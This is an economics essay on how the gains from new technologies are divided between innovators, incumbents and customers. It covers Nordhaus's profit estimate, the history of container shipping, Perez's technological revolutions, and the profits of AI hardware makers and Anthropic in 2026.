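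The innovator's share changes with these assumptions but stays small. If profits shrank by 5 percent a year instead of 20, the share would be 4.5 percent, and if they never shrank it would be 7 percent. Lowering the discount rate to 4 percent would reduce the share to 1.2 percent, because the customers' gains last longer than the innovator's. The innovator could get close to half only if its initial share were much larger.

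Nordhaus inferred that initial share from how closely profits followed productivity in American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001. If firms had kept much of what they saved, profits should have risen strongly with productivity. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) added estimates for major industries and reached the same conclusion. The alchemist in the title learns to make gold and expects to sell it at today's price, forgetting that gold will become cheap once others learn the method. Nordhaus blamed this fallacy for the bubble in internet shares.

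The commentator Tim Worstall, quoted in Econlib (2004), soon used the estimate of a "pitiful 2.2%" to defend the wealth of successful entrepreneurs. But 2 percent of a very large sum can still be a fortune, and an economy-wide average is weak evidence of what any particular founder earned or deserved.

### What the estimate leaves out

The main limitation of Nordhaus's method here is that it measures total profits, not how they are divided between incumbents and newcomers. In the example of the replacement effect, the newcomer's arrival moved 60 of profit from the incumbent to the newcomer but left the total at 100, so his method would record no gain to producers. The profit that shifts between firms can therefore be much more than 2 percent of an innovation's value, as it was when advertisers moved from newspapers to the internet.

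The method also attributes all productivity growth to innovators, though some of it comes from public research, better schooling or larger markets. If a quarter came from such sources, innovators would have kept about 3 percent of the value they created. The method counts only profit above the normal return on capital as innovators' gains, so it treats scientists' salaries and the ordinary return on research spending as costs.

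Nordhaus's data end in 2001, and producers may keep more now. Some economists estimate that the average American markup, the gap between price and the cost of producing one more unit, rose from 21 percent of that cost in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. Kim and Traina (2025), in *Markups, Production Technology, and the Cost of Capital in Financial Markets*, used a different method on listed companies from 1970 to 2022 and found that average markups stayed stable and fairly low, though the markup that only 1 percent of firms exceed rose from 10 to 25 percent. A higher markup need not mean more profit, since it may only cover spending on research or software. That would fit Kwon and colleagues' finding that profits show no long-run trend as a share of sales.

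Innovators' share is much larger in studies of corporate research. Okumura (2026), in *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation*, cites an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that research and development (R&D) returns 55.0 percent to society and 20.7 percent to the firm that pays for it, which gives the firm 38 percent of the total. A later estimate by Lucking and colleagues implies 24 percent, and Okumura's own implies 16 percent. These figures are compatible with Nordhaus's 2 percent because they measure the return on a small increase in research spending, including the part that only repays the firm's spending. Much of the return that the firm doesn't receive goes to other companies that learn from the research.

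Okumura's figure is lower mainly because earlier studies credited the innovator with the full price of the output it took from rivals. Okumura also shows that such a shift can reduce the total gain. For example, a worker who earns 100 might produce output that sells for 150 at a large firm with a 50 percent markup, but for only 120 at a small firm with a 20 percent markup. If the small firm cuts its costs and hires the worker away, the economy loses output worth 30, which partly offsets the cost saving. The loss doesn't reduce the small firm's profit, so the firm has no incentive to avoid it. In Okumura's model of American listed companies, shifts toward innovators with less than 5 percent of their market reduce the total gain. But when other firms also learn from the research, nearly all of it benefits society more than it costs.

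### Asking the customers

Another way to measure customers' gains is to ask people how much money they would need to do without a product. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, offered each of 2,000 American adults one random sum, between $1 and $500, to give up all AI chatbots for a month. From their answers, the researchers estimated that the average user would need $124.50. For 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year, while the companies' consumer revenue worldwide was about $14.2 billion. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* (2026) put the annual gain at $183 billion in July. The estimate rose because more people used the tools, though the average user valued them slightly less.

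The total depends heavily on people who named high values. The median user would have given up the tools for $11.48 a month, and if everyone valued them at that price, the total would be only about $16 billion. An average is the right basis for a total only if the high answers are genuine, and nobody in the survey actually had to give up a chatbot. But 12 percent refused even $500, so the cap may have made the estimate too low. The comparison also leaves out what businesses pay and gain.

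### Container shipping

Shipping containers transformed trade but made few of their pioneers rich. Jerry Neumann, a retired venture investor, used this history in the magazine Colossus in 2025 to argue that a technology can be revolutionary without being a good investment. Economists don't usually count containers as a general purpose technology, but containers changed costs in many industries, and the shipping companies' returns are fairly easy to trace.

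In the 1950s a typical ocean-going ship carried around 200,000 crates, bags, barrels and bales, which dockworkers stowed piece by piece. Levinson (2017) reports in *The Now-Ubiquitous Shipping Container Was an Idea Before Its Time* that sending goods across the ocean often cost 15 or even 20 percent of their value. He told Dan Wang (2016), in *An Interview With Marc Levinson, Author of "The Box"*, that the idea of a container dated from the 1700s but that almost everyone considered it uneconomic.

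Malcom McLean owned one of the largest American trucking companies. Federal rules barred truckers from owning ships, so in 1955 he sold the company and bought a shipping line, which he later named Sea-Land. On April 26, 1956, a crane in Newark loaded 58 truck bodies onto a converted tanker bound for Houston. McLean was a diversifying entrant, with money and customers from trucking. He began with coastal routes, which competitors were neglecting because they were losing the trade to trucks.

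Established lines soon followed. Matson, an American company, was running container ships in the Pacific by 1960, according to Times Higher Education's *The cube that circled the entire globe*. But each line used its own container design, and one line's cranes could not always lift another's containers. After years of failed talks about a standard, McLean let the whole industry use Sea-Land's patents on corner fittings for free. Any port could then handle any container, but Sea-Land had given up one of its few protections against imitation. In Teece's terms, the industry had settled on a dominant design that anyone could copy, and the scarce assets were now ships and terminals, which large established lines could afford.

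Around 1965, when containers began to look profitable, every large shipping line entered the business. Companies spent some $10 billion on container ships between 1967 and 1972, and capacity outgrew demand for years. Shipping is prone to price wars when it has spare capacity. Suppose a voyage costs $1 million however full the ship is, plus $100 to handle each container. If the ship holds 1,000 containers, its owner must charge $1,100 for each to break even when it is full. But if the ship is about to sail half empty, the owner gains by taking another container at any price above $100. When all the lines reason this way, rates fall far below what the lines need to pay for their ships.

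McLean got out in time by selling Sea-Land to the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds in January 1969. The shipping magnate Daniel Ludwig, who had invested $8.5 million in 1965, sold his stake for nearly six times that. Neumann found hardly anyone else who became rich from containers themselves. R.J. Reynolds was disappointed with its purchase, and McLean lost heavily when he returned to shipping. He ordered a dozen large, fuel-efficient ships for United States Lines, but oil prices then plunged, and the company filed for bankruptcy in 1986.

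Neumann says the businesses that gained most were those that used containers to ship their goods. IKEA's flat-packed furniture fitted containers well, and the company grew from a Scandinavian retailer into the world's largest furniture seller. Walmart used predictable deliveries to hold less stock. Both already competed on low prices, so shoppers received part of the savings. Other retailers did badly, including Sears and Woolworth. Furniture makers in North Carolina imported cheap pieces from China to compete with IKEA, and eventually lost their business to their Chinese suppliers. Neumann thinks containers made so few investors rich because everyone in the industry expected them. He considers this typical of the late stages of a technological revolution, and expects AI's gains to go mainly to customers too.

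### Checking the container story

Neumann wrote that the previous incumbents ended up dominating the business, which fits the shipping lines of 1970 better than those of today. Hansa's *MSC expands market share to new heights* (2026) gives the ten largest lines 84.7 percent of world capacity in June 2026. Maersk, an incumbent from before the container, has 13.8 percent, and it bought Sea-Land's international business in 1999. But MSC leads with 21.6 percent, and CMA CGM is third with 12.7. MSC dates from 1970 and CMA CGM's founding business from 1978, both after the established lines had rushed into containers. MSC wasn't an incumbent, but it wasn't a pure newcomer either, because it began with conventional cargo ships and wasn't founded to exploit containers. The founding Aponte family still controls it, as The Loadstar's *MSC, Mærsk & CMA CGM* (2026) notes. Containers made the family one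 of the richest in Europe, decades after the pioneers had sold their companies.

Shipping lines can also earn enormous profits when ships are scarce. S&P Global (2022) reported that during the pandemic an index of freight rates rose from $1,182 per forty-foot container in January 2020 to $7,276 two years later. Maersk earned about $29 billion in 2022. Because the fleet cannot change size quickly, rates fall to ruinous levels in a glut and rise steeply in a shortage, so the division of gains between lines and customers varies from year to year.

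The more serious difficulty is that customers may not have gained from containers at first. *Why Containerization Didn't Reduce Ocean Shipping Costs, At First* (Bridgman, 2021) shows from American import records that freight rates did not fall when ships adopted containers. Trade in goods suited to containers did grow, but governments had also cut tariffs on many of those goods. *Transportation Costs and International Trade in the Second Era of Globalization* (Hummels, 2007) found that ocean freight was still not much cheaper, relative to the value of the goods, than in the 1950s, largely because other costs had risen.

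Neumann dates the dramatic fall in freight costs to around 1980, more than twenty years after McLean's first voyage, but Hummels's evidence suggests the fall may have been less dramatic. Freight rates don't reflect all of the benefit. Containers also reduced theft and damage, and retailers that know when goods will arrive can keep less stock. These benefits are much harder to measure, so the claim that customers received nearly all the gains is less certain than the claim that early investors received little.

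### Workers and the direction of technology

Bridgman argues that freight rates stayed high because of the ports. Machines made dockworkers far more productive, yet labour costs at major American ports fell only a little, because the ports had market power. Dockworkers' unions also struck repeatedly until employers agreed to compensate those who lost work. On the Pacific coast, a 1960 agreement let employers mechanise freely in return for a fund of about $29 million. Thousands of dock jobs still disappeared, so the men who kept theirs did much better than the young men who might otherwise have followed them.

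Nordhaus's estimate cannot separate such gains from lower prices, because it counts everything that innovators don't keep as a benefit to the public. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson reject the common assumption that higher productivity eventually raises wages by itself. They argue that it does so only when technology makes additional workers more useful to employers and workers have enough bargaining power to claim part of the gain.

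The first condition depends on the difference between average and marginal productivity. Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 shirts a day. A new machine lets 20 people make the same number, so output per worker rises from 10 shirts to 50. But if the machine sets the pace, another worker adds nothing, and the owner has no reason to compete for staff by raising pay. A different machine might let each of the 100 workers make 15 shirts. Hiring one more person would then add 15 shirts instead of 10, and a factory that can sell them will try to attract workers from its competitors. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that the direction of technology is partly a choice, because businesses and governments influence which kind of machine engineers develop.

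Acemoglu and Johnson's main historical example is the British Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Textile machines displaced skilled workers during those decades, and trade unions were illegal for much of the period. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the change to technologies such as railways, which created many new kinds of job, and to workers' growing political and industrial power.

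Allen argued that the new industries required a lot of capital, which was scarce at first and so earned high profits. Owners reinvested those profits, and wages caught up once there was enough capital for each worker. This explanation does not require a change in power. In Gregory Clark's wage estimates, workers gained earlier than in Allen's, which would make the pause in wage growth shorter.

The American electrical boom offers mixed support for Acemoglu and Johnson's theory that workers share in the gains from technology when they have bargaining power. Industrial wages rose sharply in the 1920s even though union membership was falling. The end of mass immigration had made labour scarce, which gave workers bargaining power. This fits the theory only if that power can come from scarce labour as well as from unions.

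Steering technology towards workers is harder than explaining the past, because it is hard to predict which machines will create jobs. James Bessen found that the number of American bank tellers held up for decades after cash machines arrived, even though the machines had seemed certain to replace them. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. A government that discouraged cash machines in 1980 to protect tellers could have left fewer of them employed.

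### Leading an industry or using a technology widely

American companies pioneered container shipping, and American retailers were among those that gained most from it, but none of the ten largest container lines is American. A country can evidently gain from a technology without owning the firms that supply it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that technology usually changes the balance of power between nations in this way.

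*The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding, 2021) proposed that a country gains the decisive advantage by spreading a general purpose technology through many sectors. The standard theory holds instead that a country rises by dominating new, fast-growing industries and collecting monopoly profits from the rest of the world. For example, if a country's firms dominate an industry that makes up 3 percent of its economy, and a third of that is monopoly profit, the country is 1 percent richer. A rival that uses the technology to raise productivity by 10 percent across half its economy gains 5 percent, even if it has to import the equipment.

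The theories also differ in timing. Monopoly profits should arrive early, before imitators catch up, while widespread use should bring gains only after decades. Ding compared the theories in three historical cases.

| | Industries stressed by the standard theory | Technology whose spread Ding stresses | Skills that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's rise in the Industrial Revolution | Cotton textiles | Iron machinery | Mechanics |
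| The United States overtakes Britain before 1914 | Chemicals and electrical equipment | Interchangeable parts and machine tools | Mechanical engineers |
| Japan challenges the United States after 1960 | Chips and consumer electronics | Computers | Computer scientists and engineers |

Britain's cotton industry grew very quickly, but Ding puts more weight on the slower spread of iron machinery through other trades. In Ding's second case, Germany led in chemicals, while American manufacturers used machine tools to make products ranging from sewing machines to bicycles. The United States had an advantage because it trained many competent mechanical engineers who could adapt known methods to ordinary factories, even though it was not always ahead in science.

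Japan is the clearest test, because the two theories predict different outcomes. Japanese companies did what the standard theory recommends, most visibly in memory chips, but Japan's progress towards American income and productivity stalled in the 1990s. Ding found that computers had spread much more widely through the American economy than through Japan's, and that this gap widened during the decade. He attributes this partly to American universities, which trained far more people in computing.

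Skills are the common factor in the three cases. A few brilliant inventors can found an industry, but a technology reaches thousands of ordinary firms only if each can hire someone able to install and adapt it. Ding therefore cares less about a country's best laboratories than about how many people it trains to a good average standard. He wrote with US-China competition over AI in mind.

Three cases are too few to rule out coincidence, and each has other explanations. Japan's share and property prices collapsed after 1989, its banks spent years burdened with bad loans, and its working-age population began to shrink. Countries that lag in computer use often have other problems that slow growth. The United States had a huge domestic market and plentiful coal and iron when it overtook Britain. Ding considered some alternatives, including foreign threats and differences between national forms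 of capitalism, but no one can separate so many causes using a handful of countries. Skills may also be a result of economic success, since young people study engineering where firms are hiring engineers.

Ding has some freedom to choose technologies that fit the theory. The United States had overtaken Britain before most American factories used electricity, so Ding explains that case with interchangeable parts and machine tools, which many lists of general purpose technologies leave out. The argument would be stronger if everyone had agreed on the list before looking at which countries had risen.

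National income is also not the only source of power. A country that supplies something essential can refuse to sell it or use it against an enemy, even if its own economy is growing slowly. By 1914 the United States had a much larger economy than Britain, but British companies had laid and owned most of the world's undersea telegraph cables. Britain cut Germany's cables within hours of declaring war. In 1919, American officials had the danger of depending on foreign communications in mind when they encouraged General Electric to set up RCA.

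## Does the answer depend on how mature the technology is?

Jerry Neumann thinks container shipping enriched few investors because it arrived late in a technological revolution. He took the idea from Carlota Perez, whose book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) describes a cycle that begins with new firms and speculation and ends with a few large, established companies. If the cycle is reliable, anyone who knows a technology's stage can predict whether newcomers or incumbents will gain from it. Economists who study single industries have found a similar pattern, but it restarts with each new product.

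### Perez's five revolutions

*What Is AI's Place in History?* (Perez, 2024) defines a technological revolution as a cluster of closely related technologies, products and industries that changes the whole economy. The cluster generally includes a cheap input that every industry can use, such as oil, and a new infrastructure that makes transport or communication faster and cheaper. By this definition, no single invention can be a revolution, however powerful. Perez counts five revolutions, and in her book each has an opening event and a crash partway through.

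| Revolution | Opening event | Crash |
|---|---|---|
| Machines and factories | Arkwright's cotton mill at Cromford, 1771 | Canal panic, 1793 |
| Steam and railways | Trial of the *Rocket* locomotive, 1829 | Railway panic, 1847 |
| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | Carnegie's steelworks near Pittsburgh, 1875 | Panics of the early 1890s |
| Oil, cars and mass production | Ford's Model T, 1908 | Wall Street crash, 1929 |
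| Computing and telecommunications | Intel's microprocessor, 1971 | Dot-com crash, 2000 |

The years before the crash are the installation period, when financiers pay for experiments and new infrastructure. The years after it are the deployment period, when established producers spread the technology through the economy. Each lasts 20 to 30 years, according to Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a former IBM executive who has discussed the model with Perez since 2005.

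Each period has two phases. The first, installation, begins with irruption, when newcomers experiment and few other people expect much. Neumann pointed out in Colossus that The New York Times mentioned personal computers only four times in 1976, the year Apple was founded. Frenzy follows, when investors pour in money and companies build more railways or optical fibre than anyone can yet use. Investors who take big risks do well until the crash wipes out their paper profits.

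Deployment begins with the synergy phase, when governments bring in new rules after the crash, surplus infrastructure keeps costs low, and companies make the technology useful to ordinary customers. Patient investors do well in this phase. Growth slows in the last phase, maturity. The leading companies enter each other's markets, raise prices, cut costs, and easily absorb any invention that fits their existing business.

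The incumbents of the deployment period are often newcomers that survived the installation period. Microsoft was a start-up in 1975 and had a near-monopoly by 2000. The model therefore predicts that a revolution brings in new leaders who then become hard to displace, and it gives little reason to expect the previous era's leaders to return. Chandler found that large American companies were similarly hard to displace.

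### A bubble without irrational investors

Perez's cycle depends on the crash, which she and many others attribute largely to irrational excitement. Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, showed that share prices can rise and fall in the same way even when investors make the best possible use of what they know.

In their model, a new technology might raise or lower the economy's productivity, and nobody knows by how much. People therefore try it on a small scale and learn from the results. They adopt it throughout the economy only if the yearly gain in productivity that they expect is larger than

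−log(1 − κ) / A + ½ × (γ − 1) × A × σ².

Here κ is the share of capital that the conversion uses up, γ measures how much people dislike risk, σ is the remaining uncertainty about the gain, and A is roughly the number of years left in which to benefit. Suppose the conversion uses up 10 percent of capital, A is 10 and γ is 4. If σ is 2 percentage points, people adopt the technology only if they expect a gain of more than about 1.7 percentage points a year. If σ is 4 points, they wait until they expect a gain of about 3.5 points a year.

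Wide adoption spreads a technology's risk to the whole economy. Suppose a new company is equally likely to pay its shareholders 150, if the technology turns out well, or 50, if it turns out badly. While few businesses use the technology, a bad result barely affects investors' total wealth, so (ignoring interest) they will pay the average, 100. Good early results then raise the two possible payments to 180 and 80, and the share price to 130. Once the whole economy is about to depend on the technology, a bad result would make everyone poorer, and people value an extra dollar more when they are poorer. If a dollar is worth twice as much to them after a bad result as after a good one, the share price falls to a third of 180 plus two thirds of 80, or about 113, even though the average payment is still 130.

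Investors in the model do not expect this fall because they cannot tell in advance whether the economy will adopt the technology. If it doesn't, the risk never spreads. Historians mostly study technologies that succeeded, so they often find a boom followed by a crash and wonder why investors didn't see the crash coming.

American share prices fit the model fairly well in two periods. Pástor and Veronesi estimated beta, which is how much new-technology shares tended to move when other shares moved by 1 percent. Beta should rise as the risk spreads. For railway shares it rose from about 0.2 in 1850 to 1.8 in 1856, while railways reached Chicago and crossed the Mississippi. Between June 1853 and October 1857, railway shares fell by 58 percent and other shares by 34 percent. For the Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, beta doubled between 1997 and 2002. The index quadrupled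 between 1996 and March 2000, then lost the whole gain by October 2002, while shares on the older exchanges rose and fell much less.

The railway evidence is thin, with usable returns for at most five railway companies in any month before 1848, and a banking panic also hit share prices in 1857. Pástor and Veronesi concede that their model cannot explain overbuilding, such as the unused fibre of the 1990s, because investors in the model put almost nothing into a technology until they adopt it. They accept that irrationality may have played a part.

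The model leaves out competition between firms, so it cannot predict which ones will gain. But it shows that a collapse in newcomers' share prices is poor evidence that incumbents have won, since the technology's success can cause the collapse. High share prices can help newcomers while they last. In January 2000, two months before internet shares began to crash, the internet provider AOL agreed to buy Time Warner, a media business with much higher revenue, for about $182 billion in shares. The terms gave AOL's shareholders 55 percent of the combined company.

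### Many entrants, then a few

Perez's cycle covers a whole economy, but in 1982 the economists Michael Gort and Steven Klepper found a comparable pattern in single industries by tracing the producers of 46 new products. The number of producers typically rose for years, fell sharply in a shakeout, and then levelled off. The United States had more than 250 car makers in 1909 but only about ten by the early 1940s.

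One explanation is the arrival of a dominant design, which Teece also stressed. Car makers that had bet on steam engines or three wheels had to switch or close. Klepper later proposed an explanation that doesn't require a dominant design. Suppose $1 million of research would cut the cost of making a television set by $5. A company that makes 500,000 sets a year saves $2.5 million a year, so the research pays for itself within months. A company that makes 100,000 saves only $500,000 a year and may never recover the money if the design soon changes. Larger companies therefore do more research, their costs fall faster, and prices drop until small companies leave and new ones stop entering. Early entrants have had the most time to grow, so they tend to survive.

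Not every industry has an early shakeout. The number of American laser makers kept growing for about three decades, because surgeons, printers and factories needed different kinds of lasers and no company could use its size in one market to dominate them all. General purpose technologies also have many separate uses, and each new use can start another cycle. Google entered the computer industry almost fifty years after the first commercial machines, but only a few years after web search began.

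The history of computers is a serious problem for the idea that newcomers win early and incumbents late. The first large market for commercial computers went to IBM, an established maker of punched-card machines, and newcomers did better in several later markets. Perez's dates avoid this problem because she starts the revolution in 1971 and treats the computers of the 1950s and 1960s as forerunners.

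### Radio makers in television

Television is a better test because researchers could follow every American company that entered the industry. In *Dominance by birthright*, Klepper and Simons (2000) collected records on every US radio manufacturer, and on how long each television maker survived and how much it innovated.

Companies that had made radios came to dominate the television industry. Those with more experience in radio were more likely to start making televisions, and they tended to enter earlier, survive longer and innovate more than other entrants. Television was then at the very beginning of its life cycle, when start-ups should have had their best chance. But televisions used much of the same electronics as radios, so radio makers already had relevant skills, as well as brands and dealers, that a start-up would have had to build from nothing.

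The comparison can't fully separate what the companies learned in radio from how good they were to begin with. A company that has survived for twenty years in radio probably has good managers, who might have done well in television even if the two products had little in common.

The maturity of the television industry did not protect its early American leaders, which kept their position for decades after the shakeout but then lost it to established foreign firms. From the 1960s, Japanese manufacturers such as Sony and Matsushita, which had also made radios before televisions, took much of the American market with reliable transistor sets. General Electric, which had bought RCA in 1986, soon passed its television business to the French company Thomson. In 1995 the Korean company LG bought control of Zenith, the last big American-owned maker.

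### Is AI late in an old revolution or early in a new one?

Perez places AI inside the computing revolution, because it depends on the internet and on powerful chips, and compares it with plastics. In the 1930s, midway through the age of mass production, manufacturers developed polystyrene, nylon and synthetic rubber. These materials soon reached every industry, made many skills obsolete and ruined the economies of several countries that exported natural materials. In her view, plastics were a revolutionary technology but belonged to the mass-production revolution rather than starting a new one. AI could still lay the groundwork for a sixth revolution, perhaps together with biotechnology and new materials, as cheap steel did for the third.

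The comparison with plastics suggests that incumbents will gain, since DuPont, which introduced nylon, had been in business since 1802. But Perez calls electricity an equally impressive example of a technology that arrived during an existing revolution, the age of steel. General Electric, the American leader in electrical equipment, had grown out of start-ups. Newcomers could therefore become the leaders in AI even if it belongs to the computing revolution.

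Neumann places AI in the maturity phase and expects a few of the largest technology companies to absorb it. His main argument in Colossus is that AI did not take large companies by surprise. Apple had time to grow because established computer makers saw no demand for personal computers. Everyone could see the point of AI, so large companies entered at once. He also argues that a new revolution needs cheap experiments that require nobody's permission. Steve Wozniak could afford to build the first Apple because a competitor to Intel sold a microprocessor for $25, when Intel had launched its own at $360. Most people who experiment with AI use models that belong to large companies, which decide what users may do with them. Neumann would change his mind if anyone could train a language model on a laptop.

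Surprise may matter less than he thinks. Gas companies' shares fell in 1878 when Edison announced that he was close to a practical electric light, four years before his New York power station opened. The companies had plenty of warning, but newcomers still built most of the American electrical equipment industry.

*The AI Regime* (Moggi, 2026) also places AI within an older revolution, based on semiconductors, but attributes the concentration of the AI industry to costs. Developers have found that models improve predictably with more computing power and data, so they spend more on each generation. Serving an extra customer costs relatively little. If training a model costs $1 billion, a developer with 100 million customers needs $10 from each to cover it, while one with 10 million needs $100. The larger developer can charge less, attract more customers and learn from how they use the model.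 Companies that also own chips and data centres can design all the parts to work together.

Moggi concludes that only a few companies will lead in models and computing unless larger models stop bringing such gains or governments change who has access to the hardware. He expects more competition in applications, which cost much less to develop, although application makers depend on the prices and terms that model developers set. He also thinks AI has rearranged the leading companies more than it has replaced them. Four of the five highly valued companies he lists for 2015 (Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon) are also on his 2025 list, where the chip maker Nvidia replaces Facebook.

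High costs are a good reason to expect few leaders, but they protect incumbents only when investors are unwilling to give newcomers enough capital. Moggi names three developers that can afford the largest models, and two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, are newcomers. Railways needed far more capital than stagecoaches, yet new companies built them with investors' money. By 1850, investors had put more than $300 million into American railways, over half of it through shares.

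### What patents show

Damioli, Van Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Generating a New Paradigm?*, searched patent data for signs of a new technological revolution. They reasoned that young companies tend to lead at the start of a revolution, while large, established companies dominate later. Their data cover 23,915 companies, universities and other organisations that applied for AI patents between 2000 and 2016.

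The number of applicants per year rose from 804 to 5,531, and the 50 most active applicants' share of AI patents fell from about half to less than 30 percent. By 2016, organisations established since 2000 accounted for 55 percent of AI patents but only 25 percent of the same applicants' other patents. AI patenting also spread beyond computing and telecommunications companies, whose share dropped from about 50 to 35 percent.

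Concentration fell partly because the number of applicants grew. The top 50 made up 6 percent of all applicants in 2000 but less than 1 percent in 2016. They filed about 8 times as many patents each as the average applicant in 2000 and about 30 times as many in 2016, so their lead over the average applicant grew even as their combined share of patents shrank.

Some of the young applicants may also be old companies that merged, because Damioli and colleagues date an organisation from its foundation or its most recent consolidation. Mergers can make old companies appear new in stock market listings in the same way. The data also underrepresent American applicants and stop before the large language models that made AI a mass-market product. Finally, the industry life cycle theory predicts a rush of small entrants for any promising new product, whether or not it belongs to a new revolution.

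Damioli, Van Roy and colleagues (2025) were more cautious in the journal version, *Is artificial intelligence leading to a new technological paradigm?* They still suggested that AI might bring a new paradigm, but added that it might only be a major transformation within the computing paradigm.

### Testing Perez's scheme

Neumann uses Perez's model and agrees with her that AI belongs to the computing revolution, but they disagree about how far that revolution has gone. Neumann thinks it has reached maturity, the last of the model's four phases. Perez thinks it has only reached the threshold of a golden age, and she compares today's populism with that of the 1930s, midway through the age of mass production. If she is right, most of the deployment period is still to come, and investors are earlier in the revolution than Neumann thinks.

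The length of the computing revolution is a related problem. If installation takes 20 to 30 years, it should have ended by about 2001, which is close to when the dot-com crash came. But Wladawsky-Berger reports that whenever he asked Perez when deployment would start, she replied that neither that crash nor the later housing crash had brought the necessary financial correction. In 2017 she said that computing had changed everyday life more deeply, and in more of the world, than any earlier revolution, but had not yet transformed the overall way of life as completely. She may be right, but if a crash counts as the turning point only when deployment follows it, no crash can prove the model wrong.

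Five cases, one of them unfinished, are also very few for a model with four phases and a crash. Perez chose the dates with hindsight, and they are not fixed. She dates the start of the age of mass production to the Model T in 1908 in her book, but to Ford's assembly line in 1913 in her 2024 article. She uses the British railway crash of 1847, while Pástor and Veronesi place the turning point for American railways ten years later. Damioli and colleagues divide history differently again, grouping electricity with the engines and chemicals that led to mass production and beginning the digital revolution with mainframes.

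Bubbles are not a reliable guide to the dates either. Pástor and Veronesi mention booms in electronics shares in the early 1960s and biotechnology shares in the 1980s. Most biotechnology shares lost three quarters of their value when the latter boom collapsed, but neither episode marks a turning point in Perez's scheme. Anyone who only looks for a bubble in each revolution will miss those that occurred at other times.

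How electricity is classified matters most to the question of whether incumbents or newcomers gain. Perez counts it as part of the age of steel because electrical equipment and long-distance cables needed cheap steel. By the same reasoning, the computing revolution could count as part of the electrical one, since every computer needs electricity. Factories did not get most of the benefit of electric power until the 1920s, when her scheme is already in the frenzy phase of mass production. General Electric's rise is an example of newcomers winning early if electricity was its own revolution, but of newcomers winning well into a revolution if it was a later development in the age of steel. Neumann expects AI companies to find that kind of late win almost impossible.

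## Who holds the gains and the power in AI now?

Jerry Neumann's doubt that a new company could capture large gains from AI looks hard to defend at the end of 2026. Anthropic started in 2021, and investors valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). But established companies supply most of its computing, own more than a quarter of its shares and collect the payments for almost half of its sales. Its success has therefore enriched several of them, and some earn far larger profits than Anthropic does.

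### Chips and memory

Hardware makers have earned the clearest profits from AI so far. Nvidia reported revenue of about $216 billion and a net profit of about $120 billion for the year to January 2026. It had sold graphics chips since the 1990s and entered data-centre computing from that neighbouring market, much as radio makers entered television. There it overtook the incumbent, Intel. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, was founded in 1987 and had a net profit margin of about 45 percent in 2025.

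Three established companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need. Memory now accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the cost of an AI chip's components. SK Hynix's operating profit was almost half of its revenue in 2025. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that contract prices for standard memory chips then rose by about 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026.

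The memory makers owe much of this profit to a shortage. New factories will add little capacity before 2027 or 2028, so buyers are bidding against each other for the existing supply. Shipping lines also earned record profits during the pandemic because capacity was short. Memory prices have collapsed after earlier booms.

Share prices give a different ranking from profits. In November 2026 investors valued Nvidia at $3.6 trillion, only about twice as much as Anthropic, which had made an operating loss over the previous nine months.

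### Renting out computers

Cloud providers buy many of these chips and rent them out. Amazon's cloud business made an operating profit of about $46 billion on revenue of $129 billion in 2025. Amazon told investors to expect about $200 billion of capital spending across the company in 2026, much of it for AI, so a good part of its cloud profit goes to hardware suppliers.

Matsuoka, a computer scientist at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, argues that companies with older chips have a lasting advantage over those that must buy new ones. A chip that runs a language model spends most of its time fetching data from memory. He therefore measures cost in dollars per petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data moved:

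cost per petabyte = (purchase cost + electricity + operations, all per hour) / petabytes moved per hour

On his assumptions, an Nvidia H100 that is already paid for costs about $0.32 an hour to run and moves about 6 petabytes of data in that time, or 5.4 cents per petabyte. A new GB300 moves almost 16 petabytes an hour. Its electricity and operations cost only $0.40 an hour, but its purchase price, spread over four years, adds about $2.36, for a total of 17.4 cents per petabyte. At a price of 10 cents per petabyte, a company would make money running an H100 it has already paid for but lose money on a new GB300.

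The old factory in the earlier example had the same advantage, because its owner could ignore money already spent. But Matsuoka calls any company with paid-for chips an incumbent, whatever its age, so the term includes SpaceXAI, which grew out of an AI developer founded in 2023. SpaceXAI has leased a data centre with more than 200,000 chips to Anthropic. The advantage is also smaller for the largest models, because spreading a model over more chips slows it down. One recent model needs about ten of the older H100s but only three GB300s.

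His figures come from scenarios with assumed prices, and they don't imply that buying early is always safe. He estimates that the planned data centres will pay for themselves only if demand for AI output roughly doubles every year for four years. The companies that laid too much optical fibre in the 1990s made a similar bet.

### What Anthropic earns and what it owes

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its amended prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The main causes of the loss were a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations and $5.0 billion of computing that Anthropic rented at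 short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity it orders years ahead.

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion, and its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used. Radar Digital's *Anthropic closes US$ 93.5 billion IPO and shares fall 8.5%* (2026) puts its net loss much higher, at $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion. About $94.3 billion of that net loss came from revaluing notes and other instruments, many of them convertible into shares. If a note converts into ten shares and the share price rises from $10 to $50, the note's value rises from $100 to $500. The company that issued it records a $400 loss, although it has paid out nothing.

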